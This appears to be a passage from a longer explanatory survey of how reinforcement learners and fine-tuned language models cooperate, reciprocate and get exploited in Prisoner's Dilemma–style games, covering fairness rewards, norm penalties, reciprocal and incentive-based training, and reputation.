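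The learner needs both goals, equality and a high total payoff. A learner that pursued only equality got equal payoffs, but often with a lot of defection, and one that combined equality with selfishness did about as badly as a selfish learner. A learner that pursued only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it in most runs. This learner had the w = 1 reward in repeated play, and it failed even though it could have used strategies that punish defection. As the partner moves towards permanent defection, punishing it lowers the total, so the learner stops punishing. Selfish opponents also exploit language models trained on summed rewards.

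McAvoy and colleagues also compared their simulations with an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous computer program. People could earn the most against either program by cooperating in every round, but against the extortionate one they would have earned about 0.19 euros a round while the program earned 0.37. People's cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program and stayed at about 33% against the extortionate one. In the simulations, fairness-minded learners also held back from full cooperation with the extortionate program, while selfish learners came to cooperate with both. An aversion to inequality can therefore cost an agent money, and an owner who cares only about the game reward would want the agent to accept the 0.19 euros.

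The near-perfect scores warrant caution for other reasons too. The researchers chose σ separately for each game, usually picking the value that earned the fairness-minded learner the most against a selfish one, though a single value of 0.25 gave similar results. The learner must be able to compare its payoff with its opponent's. When one player's cooperation is worth more than the other's, equal payoffs are not a good measure of fairness, and the rule needs an adjustment. The opponents were ordinary selfish learners, copies and fixed programs, and none had trained to exploit the fairness goal.

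### Which learning rule spreads

In all of the games, a selfish learner earned at least as much on average as its fairness-minded partner. But whether selfish learning wins in the long run depends on what each learning rule earns across the whole population. McAvoy and colleagues modelled a large population in which players meet at random and the rule with the higher average payoff becomes more common.

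When fairness-minded learners are rare, nearly all their partners are selfish. They can invade if they earn more against selfish learners than selfish learners earn against each other. Selfish learners can invade a fairness-minded population if they earn more there than its members earn among themselves. The results in the main game depended on how many learning steps the players had before the comparison:

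- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over, because the fairness-minded learner has paid for its early cooperation and the partner has not yet responded.
- With somewhat more, neither rule can invade the other, and whichever is common enough at the start wins.
- After about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning takes over even if only one player in a thousand starts with it.

With enough learning steps, fairness-minded learning also won in the other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Stag Hunt. It had no clear advantage in games where two selfish learners already reached the highest total payoff, even when they divided it unequally. Selection acts on average payoffs, so a more equal division does not help a rule spread.

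Population structure strengthens the result. If players interact only with their neighbours on a network, learners with the same rule form clusters, and clusters of fairness-minded learners earn more than clusters of selfish ones. In one standard model, neighbours compete to fill the place of a player who dies. The network structure then adds roughly (F − S′)/(k − 2) to a fairness-minded learner's payoff against a selfish one and subtracts the same amount from the selfish learner's payoff. Here F is what two fairness-minded learners earn from each other, S′ is what two selfish learners earn, and k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, the adjustment is about half the difference between F and S′, so fairness-minded learning may need fewer steps to take over.

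These results compare only two rules, and a third might beat both. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) raises the wider question of whether any learning rule can guarantee the best joint outcome while giving no player a reason to abandon that rule.

### When caring about others pays

Economists study a related problem using the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people choose actions according to their preferences, but the material payoffs of those actions determine which preferences spread. Preferences correspond to the training reward, and material payoffs to the game reward. McAvoy and colleagues review this literature and identify two main conditions under which concern for others can survive: other players can see it, or people with similar preferences tend to meet.

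A preference for the other player's payoff can serve as a commitment when the other player knows about it. In the game with R = 3.5, if a selfish partner moves first, an agent with w = 0.2 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A partner who knows this cooperates to get 3.5 rather than 1, and the agent also gets 3.5. If the partner cannot see the agent's reward and assumes the agent is selfish, the partner defects and both get 1.

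Some kinds of concern for others do not benefit an agent even when its partner can see them. If the partner can see that an agent has w = 1, it knows that the agent will answer defection with cooperation, so it defects and gets 4 while the agent gets 0. A visible preference benefits the agent only if it changes the partner's behaviour in the agent's favour.

In games where players choose an amount instead of one of two moves, even a slight concern for the other player's payoff can raise a player's own. A player who already chooses the amount that is best for itself loses almost nothing by giving slightly more, because its payoff is nearly flat around that point. If the partner responds by giving more in return, the gain can outweigh the loss. McAvoy and colleagues cite a model of resource sharing in which this happens. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, so in a single round, giving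 weight to the other player's payoff doesn't change a player's move until that weight reaches a threshold.

Preferences lose this advantage when opponents can't observe them. Suppose everyone in a population has w = 0.2 in the R = 3.5 game and they all cooperate. A selfish newcomer whom nobody can recognise earns 4 a round to their 3.5, so selfishness spreads. If the others can recognise the newcomer, they defect against it and it earns 1. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, quote an earlier conclusion that with unobservable preferences the indirect approach "leads to no new results" beyond those of ordinary evolutionary game theory. They find an exception across a range of games. When players have no idea what their opponents will do, those who minimise regret can outperform those who maximise their worst possible payoff, but because they handle uncertainty well rather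 than because they care about the other player's payoff.

Concern for others can also raise a player's own payoff when opponents can't see it, if similar types meet often enough. In the earlier game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player might meet its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare unconditional cooperator then averages 3r, while the defectors around it average about 1, so cooperation can spread when r exceeds 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators averages 4 − 3r, which is also less than the cooperators' 3 when r exceeds 1/3. Biologists know this effect from kin selection, where r is the relatedness of the players. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) treats kin selection as a change to the payoff matrix, where relatedness has the same role as the weight w in the training reward.

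The fairness-minded learners needed neither condition, since they succeeded in a randomly mixed population without knowing each other's learning rules. Because play was repeated, their partners could respond to their reciprocation. A selfish learner does not have to know why its partner reciprocates, as long as it can tell that cooperating more raises its own payoff. Learning this takes time, so an agent that meets each partner only briefly may lose payoff by cooperating early and never recover it.

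## Language models rewarded for not betraying a cooperator

In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a weight on the other player's payoff cannot separate cooperators from defectors, because the threshold of 1/3 is the same for both. A designer can instead write the distinction into the training reward, by penalising the agent for defecting against a player who has just cooperated and for nothing else. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent with this reward deontological, after the branch of ethics that judges acts by whether they break a duty. In each round, its training reward is

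- −ξ if the agent defects and the other player cooperated in the previous round
- 0 otherwise

where ξ is the size of the penalty. The agent's own payoff does not appear. The agent needs to remember only the other player's last move, whereas an agent rewarded for the sum of the payoffs has to observe or estimate what the other player earned.

### Who exploits whom

Tennant and colleagues compared six Q-learners that saw both moves of the previous round. One was selfish, and the other five had an intrinsic reward, which a designer can add to the game reward or, as here, use instead of it. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a player could guarantee itself at least 2 a round by defecting. Each pair played 10,000 rounds while their exploration rate fell from 100% to zero, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

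| Agent | Training reward | Result against the selfish agent | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | mutual defection | mutual defection |
| Utilitarian | sum of both payoffs | exploited in every run | mutual cooperation |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the other cooperated | exploited in every run | mutual cooperation |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | exploited in every run | mutual cooperation |
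| Equality | 1 − (difference in payoffs ÷ sum of payoffs) | mutual defection | mutual defection in half of the runs |
| Mixed | half equality, half kindness | exploited in every run | mutual cooperation |

The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. Four of the five moral agents kept cooperating with it and earned 1 point a round when they could have earned 2, which counts as exploitation under the strictest of the three standards.

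Only the equality agent defended itself. Its reward is 1 when both players make the same move and 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 when their moves differ, so it gains by matching its partner. A weakness of this reward is that mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation. The equality agent also exploited the four cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, since the agent gradually came to cooperate in longer runs.

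Adding an equality reward did not protect the kind agent. With the kindness bonus scaled to 1 and equal weights on kindness and equality, the agent gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and only 0.5 for defecting. By this arithmetic, it should start to defend itself once equality has more than 5/8 of the weight. In the experiments, only very high weights on equality made it more defensive.

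The selfish agent exploited the four cooperative agents less often in games with less temptation or less fear. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and the selfish agent exploited them in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, it did so in at most 43%.

### Why the norm does not teach retaliation

The norm reward does not explain why the deontological agent cooperated with a permanent defector. After the other player defects, neither cooperating nor defecting breaks the norm, so both earn a reward of zero.

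All Q-values in the 2023 Q-learning experiments start at zero. Cooperating never brings a penalty, and the best continuation is always worth zero, so the estimate for cooperating stays at zero in every state. The estimate for defecting falls below zero only in the two states where the other player has just cooperated. In the other two states, both estimates stay at zero however long the agent trains, so its move depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program had broken ties at random, the agent would have defected in half of its rounds against the selfish opponent.

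The reward therefore did not teach the agent its reported cooperation with defectors. A second penalty, for cooperating with a player who has just defected, would give the agent a reason to retaliate and turn it into a tit-for-tat player. Tennant and colleagues mention a norm of punishing defectors as a topic for future study.

Without such a penalty, retaliation has to come from another source. The designer can add the game payoff to the reward, or the agent can learn to retaliate from the opponents it meets in training. A language model also starts with behaviour it learned before training on the game.

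### Fine-tuning a language model

In 2025 the same three researchers tried these rewards on Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the model changes at each step.

The prompt described the Prisoner's Dilemma without naming it and called the two moves action1 and action2, so that the model could not just recall what people have written about the game. Each of the 1,000 training episodes began with a random pair of previous moves. The model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against another copy of itself that was also training, before each update. It lost 6 points for any reply other than the two permitted words. The researchers set ξ to 3 and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

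The four training rewards were the game payoff, the norm penalty, the sum of both players' payoffs, and the game payoff combined with the norm penalty. The table gives the immediate advantage of cooperating over defecting under each reward, calculated with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Training reward | Other player has just cooperated | Other player has just defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | −1 | −1 |
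| Norm penalty | +3 | 0 |
| Sum of payoffs | +2 | +2 |
| Game payoff and norm penalty | +2 | −1 |

These figures don't depend on the agent's previous move or the other player's current move, so the four states reduce to two. Only the combined reward favours different moves in the two columns, and an agent that follows it plays tit-for-tat. Any penalty larger than the gain from defecting (1 here) has this effect.

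The model trained on the game payoff learned to defect against tit-for-tat. Always defecting is a best response to tit-for-tat only when g is below 1/3, though the researchers describe the result as a classic Nash equilibrium. The model probably learned to defect because the training scored each reply by the payoff of its own round, so the retaliation a round later never counted against the defection. That would make g effectively zero, and the game payoff would then reward defecting.

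The model trained on the sum of payoffs learned to cooperate, and later tests showed that it did so almost regardless of the other player's last move. The model trained on the combined reward avoided betraying cooperators and cooperated in about half of its moves overall. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random previous moves also cooperate half the time on average, because some pairs always cooperate, some always defect and the rest take turns retaliating. The result is therefore consistent with the last row of the table.

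The norm penalty alone stopped the model from betraying cooperators in nearly 100% of cases. During training, the model also developed a general preference for cooperation, which the reward did not encourage. But when the researchers tested the trained models with new action words against an opponent that moved at random, those trained on the norm mostly defected after the opponent defected. The same reward permitted both behaviours because it penalised only betraying a cooperator.

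The training opponent may have contributed to the early cooperation. Tit-for-tat defects only after the model has defected, so a model that always cooperates encounters a defection only from the random starting moves, in about one round out of five. In the other rounds it learns to choose action1. Since the same parameters produce its answers in every state, some of that preference can carry over to the rounds after a defection. A training term that penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour counteracts this.

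If the training opponent always defected, the norm penalty would be zero in every round after the random start. The model would learn to give permitted answers but would otherwise change little.

When two models trained against each other at the same time, the game payoff and the norm penalty led to results similar to those against tit-for-tat. The other two rewards led to slightly more defection than before.

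The researchers also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness. They trained models on the game payoff for 500 episodes, then on either the norm penalty or the sum of payoffs for another 500. Cooperation recovered, but not to the level of models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, the retrained models played much like those trained only on a moral reward. The moral phase was half as long as in the main experiments, which may partly explain the gap during training.

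### One recipe, two models

A comparison on a model card, the page that describes a released model, shows that results can depend a lot on the base model. The developer moralgym used the same recipe to train two small models, Gemma-2-2B-IT (the model from the 2025 experiments) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The reward was the normalised game payoff, minus a penalty of 0.75 whenever the model defected against a player who had just cooperated. Each training example was a single round against tit-for-tat with an invented history, in which the other player had cooperated 75% of the time. The payoffs changed between episodes so that the model could not memorise a single matrix.

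The card gives the probability of cooperating after each possible previous round.

| Previous round | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 0.94 |
| Agent cooperated, other defected | 0 | 1 |
| Agent defected, other cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1 |

Gemma became a strict reciprocator and Mistral an almost unconditional cooperator. Against a permanent defector, Gemma would earn 1 point a round and Mistral would earn 0. Mistral's few defections came after mutual cooperation, which is one of the two states where the norm forbids defection.

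Unlike the norm alone, this reward favours retaliation. If the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, defecting gains the agent 0.25, and nothing offsets that gain after the opponent has defected. The game payoff was included to supply the incentive to retaliate that the norm lacks. Gemma learned to retaliate, but the incentive wasn't enough for Mistral.

The training mix may explain this. In three quarters of the examples, the other player has just cooperated, and cooperating earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 more than defecting. In the remaining quarter, the other player has just defected, and defecting earns 0.25 more. Averaged over all examples, the incentive to cooperate is six times as strong as the incentive to defect. A model that ignores the other player's last move will therefore learn to always cooperate.

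The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), may have made this worse. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model already cooperates in every sampled reply to a defection, all the replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

This is weak evidence about Gemma and Mistral in general. The comparison comes from a model card, not a controlled study, and the released Mistral checkpoint had trained for only 70 steps. Different seeds or longer training might change the pattern. Still, the comparison shows that a designer cannot assume that a recipe that produced reciprocity in one model will do so in another.

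### What models do before any such training

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) measured how nine language models behave in social dilemmas without extra training. Their test, MoralSim, puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game into business stories where defecting means misreporting earnings to a partner, violating users' privacy or selling a harmful product. The models received no explicit goal and played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected.

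The share of moral actions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In a neutral version with no moral story, it ranged from 0% to 34%, and all nine models cooperated more with the story than without it. So the wording of the task also affects what a model does when its training reward is the same for either choice.

Backmann and colleagues also report how closely each model's moves matched the opponent's previous move. Together the two averages give a rough estimate of how often each model cooperated with each opponent in the moral stories:

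| Model | With the cooperator | With the defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 13% | 2% |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated the cooperator about equally well, but Claude withdrew most of its cooperation from the defector and GPT-4o-mini withdrew hardly any. A norm against betrayal would require little change in how either model treats cooperators. If it didn't change their other habits, GPT-4o-mini would remain easy to exploit, while Claude would not be. Nobody has run that experiment on these models, and the fine-tuned Gemma drifted towards general cooperation, which is a reason to doubt that their other habits would stay the same.

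### Showing the model what to prefer

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) avoid the gap by giving the model an answer for every situation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, they use supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers instead of learning from a reward. They found that GPT-4o cooperates too much and responds weakly to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini comes closer to maximising its payoff. Their method trains models to act like one of two characters from economics, either *Homo economicus*, which maximises its own payoff, or *Homo moralis*, which also gives weight to what would happen if the other player acted as it does.

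In the standard version, *homo moralis* values a move at

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if both players made that move

where k is the degree of morality. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 4(1 − k) + k, or 4 − 3k. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting 1. In both cases the agent prefers to cooperate when k is above 1/3.

In a single round of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, *homo moralis* has the same flaw as an agent that weighs the other player's payoff. Examples calculated from such a preference give the model a clear action against a defector, but when k is above 1/3 that action is to cooperate. To teach retaliation, the examples would have to cover repeated play or use a preference that depends on the other player's past moves.

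### Does the norm transfer?

An owner who fine-tunes a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma presumably wants it to behave well elsewhere. The 2025 experiments tested the models on the Stag Hunt, Chicken and two other coordination games, with new action words and an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the moral reward the model got.

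Models trained on the norm had very little regret by that standard in all five games, including the original. They almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. Models trained on the sum of payoffs transferred less well. They cooperated whatever the payoffs were, even in a game where the two players get the highest total by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperating maximises the total, so training on that game could not teach the models to distinguish the two.

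The norm has an advantage in such tests because a model can follow it without reading the payoffs. A model that always cooperates never violates it, and models trained on the sum of payoffs followed it about as well as models trained on the norm itself. Low regret therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

Two further tests suggest that the models had partly learned to favour particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the models' behaviour changed because they could not reason about the familiar words with their meanings reversed. The models also tended to repeat their trained pattern when unrelated prompts offered the same two words without payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous move.

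*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the test games are so similar to the training game that success in them is weak evidence of generalisation. This objection is fair, since all five games offer two moves and a table of payoffs in nearly the same prompt. The paper also criticises the training for rewarding only the final answer, which makes the model's reasons for choosing it hard to interpret.

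*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, tests transfer between less similar tasks. It trained language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games and then placed them in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games. In these games, N players each choose how much to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor a, between 1 and N, and split equally. Each contributor therefore gets back only a/N of every point they put in, although the group as a whole gains.

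Training on pairwise reciprocity games, a family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce this transfer. Transfer also required a game whose complexity suited the model's ability. A norm against betraying one partner can therefore carry over to other two-player matrix games without making a model less harmful in very different settings.

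## Agents that reward and punish each other

A penalty for betraying cooperators gives an agent no reason to retaliate against defectors. The designer can supply that reason by making the training reward depend on what the other player has done to the agent so far. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built such agents, called Reciprocators, in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator gets the game reward plus an intrinsic reward for returning favours and harms. If the other player is learning, it should find that it gets more reward by helping the Reciprocator than by hurting it.

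### A running balance of favours and harms

A Reciprocator first estimates how much the other player's latest move helped or hurt it. It takes its own Q-value for the moves that both players made, and subtracts the average Q-value over the moves the other player might have made instead:

I = Q(s, a, b) − Σ π(b′) Q(s, a, b′)

Here a is the Reciprocator's move, b is the other player's move, and π(b′) is the probability with which the other player usually chooses b′. A second estimate, J, measures the Reciprocator's influence on the other player's return in the same way. The agent then keeps a balance B:

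B(t) = B(t−1) + I(t) − J(t)

reciprocal reward = B(t−1) × J(t)

Zhou and colleagues multiply the reciprocal reward by a weight and add it to the game reward. Subtracting J lets the agent stop rewarding or punishing once it has reciprocated enough. Otherwise, a single helpful or harmful act could motivate endless rewards or punishments.

Suppose both players of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game usually cooperate half the time, and count only the current round. Cooperating gives the other player 3 points more than defecting does, so cooperating has an influence of 1.5 and defecting has an influence of −1.5. If the Reciprocator cooperates and the other player defects, the balance falls from 0 to −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. In the next round, the Reciprocator's reciprocal reward is −4.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting, so it retaliates. If the roles are reversed, the balance is 3 and the Reciprocator gets 4.5 for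 cooperating, which far outweighs the one point it could gain by defecting.

The Reciprocator estimates the other player's usual behaviour from several past episodes and updates the estimate only periodically, as a defence against manipulation. If it updated after every episode, an opponent could quickly make defection look normal, and a rare act of cooperation would then count as a large favour.

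### Results against other learners

Zhou and colleagues tested the design in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The opponents included naive learners and three methods that take the other player's learning into account. LOLA, from Foerster and colleagues, anticipates the opponent's next update. M-MAML learns a starting strategy that does well once both players begin to learn. MFOS learns to steer an opponent by training against it over many runs.

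| Opponent | Reciprocator earns | Opponent earns | Naive learner earns against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |

The Reciprocator earned close to the payoff for mutual cooperation against every opponent. MFOS earned slightly more than the Reciprocator, which counts as exploitation by one of the three standards, but a naive learner lost far more to MFOS. MFOS also had the advantage of observing thousands of parallel training runs beforehand.

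In Coins, a naive learner facing a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour, and both players earned positive scores. MFOS scored well against the naive learner mainly by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA when it had to model its opponent. Zhou and colleagues concede that giving both players the intrinsic reward arguably turns the dilemma into a cooperative game. The result with the naive learner is better evidence because that opponent cared only about its own score.

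### Opponents that never change

All of these opponents were learners, which may matter because of how the formula scores moves. If the other player cooperates with probability p, a cooperative move counts as 3(1 − p) and a defection as −3p. Over time these average to zero for any p. The balance therefore reflects changes from the other player's usual rate of cooperation, and a player that usually defects leaves it no lower than one that usually cooperates.

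This should do little harm against a permanent defector. Once the Reciprocator has learned to expect defection, the defector's moves have no measured influence, and the game reward trains the Reciprocator to defect. A permanent cooperator gets less protection, because its cooperation also stops counting as a favour once the Reciprocator expects it.

In the sampled version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator's cooperation with a naive learner similarly rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that the intrinsic reward faded as the learner became predictable, so the Reciprocator began to exploit it. That exploitation changed the balance and made further defection disadvantageous, so the Reciprocator cooperated again.

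The Reciprocator must also observe the other player's rewards to estimate J. An opponent with hidden or unusual goals might not value what the Reciprocator offers as a reward.

### Matching a partner's niceness

An earlier design compares the two players by a common standard. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents, which they called innovators, alongside imitators. An imitator gets the game reward plus a scaled version of

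−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

where N is the niceness of a player's recent actions. In one version, the designer defines niceness by hand. In Coins, for example, each coin that a player takes from the other lowers its niceness, and older offences count for less. In the other version, a neural network learns how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected return, and applies the same estimates to the imitator's own actions.

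Because of this common standard, even a fully predictable partner can set the level of cooperation. An imitator minimises the difference by defecting against a permanent defector and cooperating with a permanent cooperator. The learned version has a weakness here because it has no good estimate for actions the innovator never takes. Eccles and colleagues added a penalty for such actions, which pushes the imitator towards copying its partner's moves directly.

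Both versions produced more cooperation in Coins than selfish training, but less than the agent of Lerer and Peysakhovich, which switches between precomputed policies. They also worked in two larger games with one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The innovator learned to lead cleaning trips, and the imitators joined in. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many, the imitators again raised the group's total.

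Copying the innovator's policy without the niceness reward did no better than selfish training in Cleanup. The innovator's cooperation also depended on the imitators. When Eccles and colleagues let several copies of a trained innovator continue learning together, the copies soon stopped contributing.

The experiments did not include an innovator that always defects. By the formula, four imitators would copy such an innovator and defect, even though they could have cooperated with one another. The learned version also requires a symmetric game, because the imitator evaluates itself using estimates learned from its partner's position.

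### Reciprocity from uncertain loyalties

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that learned to reciprocate without being rewarded for reciprocity. In each training episode, random weights determine how much of one another's game rewards the agents receive. With two players, both are selfish in half of the episodes, and in the rest each player's training reward is a random mixture of the two payoffs. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differs between agents.

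With Baker's payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, a player gains by cooperating only if it gives the other player's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own. An agent that does not know whether its partner gives the agent's payoff that much weight must judge from the partner's moves.

For testing, Baker removed the noise and the shared rewards, so every agent kept only its own payoff. Agents with ordinary selfish training always defected. Those trained under random preferences cooperated with each other, and over ten rounds they defected more often against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Cooperation emerged sooner when there was more uncertainty during training. When agents in the same group shared rewards almost equally and knew it, reciprocity never appeared.

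Baker also varied what the two agents knew, to find out whether noise alone was enough:

- With separate noise levels and separate noisy readings, the agents became reciprocal.
- With the same noise level but separate readings, they cooperated with each other but retaliated less, and often kept cooperating with a fixed defector.
- With the same noise level and the same readings, they ended in mutual defection.

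Reciprocity depended on each agent knowing something the other did not. In the standard training, each agent also had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself. Without this, reciprocity was much less stable, probably because agents that all learn the same strategy rarely give one another anything to react to.

In a three-player version, agents could watch the others play. An agent that had watched a stranger defect was more likely to defect when the two first met. Agents were less reliable at remembering a former partner's good conduct. In some runs they cooperated with that partner up to 60% more than with a known defector, but far from consistently. They became considerably more reliable with more past play.

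Of the three designs, Baker's was tested most directly against opponents that neither learn nor share the agent's reward. However, the tests measured the difference in the number of defections, not the payoff. One test classed an agent as reciprocal if it defected just once more in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator, so a reciprocal agent could still lose a lot. Baker also did not train a new opponent to exploit the finished agents.

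The method needs a lot of training in complex games. In Oasis, a simulated world where three agents compete for food that can support only two, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. In Cleanup and Harvest, random but known preferences were enough, so uncertainty was unnecessary.

### Paying another agent to cooperate

Reciprocators can reward an opponent only through their moves in the game. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) added a separate channel through which agents can reward each other. Each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function, which takes the other players' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them. The recipient's policy learns from the game reward plus the rewards from other agents.

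Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with such payments, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the effect through the recipient's learning step. If θ stands for the recipient's parameters and η for those of the payer's incentive function, each round of training has two stages:

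1. The recipient updates its policy: θ̂ = θ + β × (gradient of game reward plus payments).
2. The agents play again with the new policies, and the payer adjusts η to raise its own game reward minus α times what it paid.

The gradient for the second stage is the effect of the payment on θ̂ multiplied by the effect of the change in θ̂ on the payer's game reward. To compute it, the payer needs the recipient's parameters or an estimate of them from the recipient's behaviour.

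In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its opponent gains 3, so if the opponent transfers between 1 and 3 in return, both can end up better off than under mutual defection. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a memoryless version of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they follow exact gradients. In experiments with sampled play, pairs came close to mutual cooperation.

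In the Escape Room game, one player can leave through a door for 10 points only if another loses 1 point by pulling a lever. The highest total is 9 with two players, or 8 with three if two must pull the lever. Agents with incentive functions came close to both totals, while ordinary learners ended with negative scores. Letting ordinary learners give rewards as one more action helped only in some runs. In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other collected apples and rewarded it for cleaning.

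When only one player could pay, however, the paying agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to defect while its payments kept a naive learner cooperating. With the payoffs used here and a payment of 1.1, the payer would get 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 a round and the recipient 1.1. The recipient would do slightly better than under mutual defection, but only while the payments continued.

### When the payments stop

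The payer has an incentive to stop paying once the recipient cooperates almost every time. Suppose the recipient cooperates with probability x, a logistic function of a single parameter, and receives a payment u for cooperating. One learning step changes the parameter by βx(1 − x)(u − 1). Each act of cooperation is worth 3 points to the payer, so raising the payment slightly brings a benefit of about 3β[x(1 − x)]² per unit of increase, at a cost of αx. As x approaches 1, the benefit shrinks to zero while the cost approaches α.

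The benefit falls from about 0.19β at x = 0.5 to about 0.0003β at x = 0.99, while the cost almost doubles. A payer that looks one learning step ahead therefore cuts its payments when the recipient cooperates almost every time. The recipient also reacts slowly if payments end at x = 0.99, because its parameter then falls by only 0.01β per step, compared with 0.25β at x = 0.5. Until it learns to defect, it gets close to 0 a round instead of the 1 it could get by defecting.

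*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) demonstrated the problem in an Escape Room where the door was worth only 1.1 points. An agent lost 1 point by pulling the lever, so a fair reward for pulling it would have to be between 1 and 1.1 points. Independent learners stayed where they were and scored 0. With incentive functions, one agent learned to pull the lever, the other stopped rewarding it, and the first kept pulling. The second agent kept the whole reward from the door, while the first lost about a point per episode.

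Chelărescu measures exploitation as how much better an agent would have done as an independent learner, counting payments as income. The result therefore depends on how well independent learners do. In the original game with 10 points at the door, independent learners both rush to the closed door and lose 1 each. An agent that pulls the lever without being paid also loses 1, so its measured exploitation is zero, even though its partner gets 10.

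The proposed remedy was to let agents reject payments. An agent that rejected a payment learned nothing from it, but the payer still lost the amount it had paid. This stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents returned to a score of 0. The remedy probably targets the wrong moment, because the recipient's losses came after the payments had ended, when there was nothing left to reject. The recipient needed to stop working when the payments stopped. Chelărescu recognises this, comparing the recipient to a worker who cannot go on strike.

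In Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river earned about 100, while the agent that collected the apples and transferred reward to the cleaner ended at about −60. Independent learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the collector tried to transfer less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. Letting agents transfer reward can therefore harm either agent, depending on which one can more easily stop cooperating.

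Incentive functions offer little protection against an opponent that does not learn. Rewards cannot change its behaviour, so the best response is to give none. But an agent that assumes its opponent is learning would calculate the effect of a learning step that never happens. It could mistake a fixed opponent that cooperates half the time for a learner that needs a larger reward, and keep rewarding it. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from misusing the ability to reward each other.

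### Reputation as part of the reward

In a large population, an agent may meet a partner too rarely to reward or punish it directly, but other players can pass on what they have seen. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built reputation into the training reward with a method called LR2:

training reward = [β + (1 − β) × reputation] × game reward

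An agent's reputation is a running average, from 0 to 1, of the ratings its neighbours give it. Each agent also learns how to rate its neighbours so that they behave in ways that benefit it.

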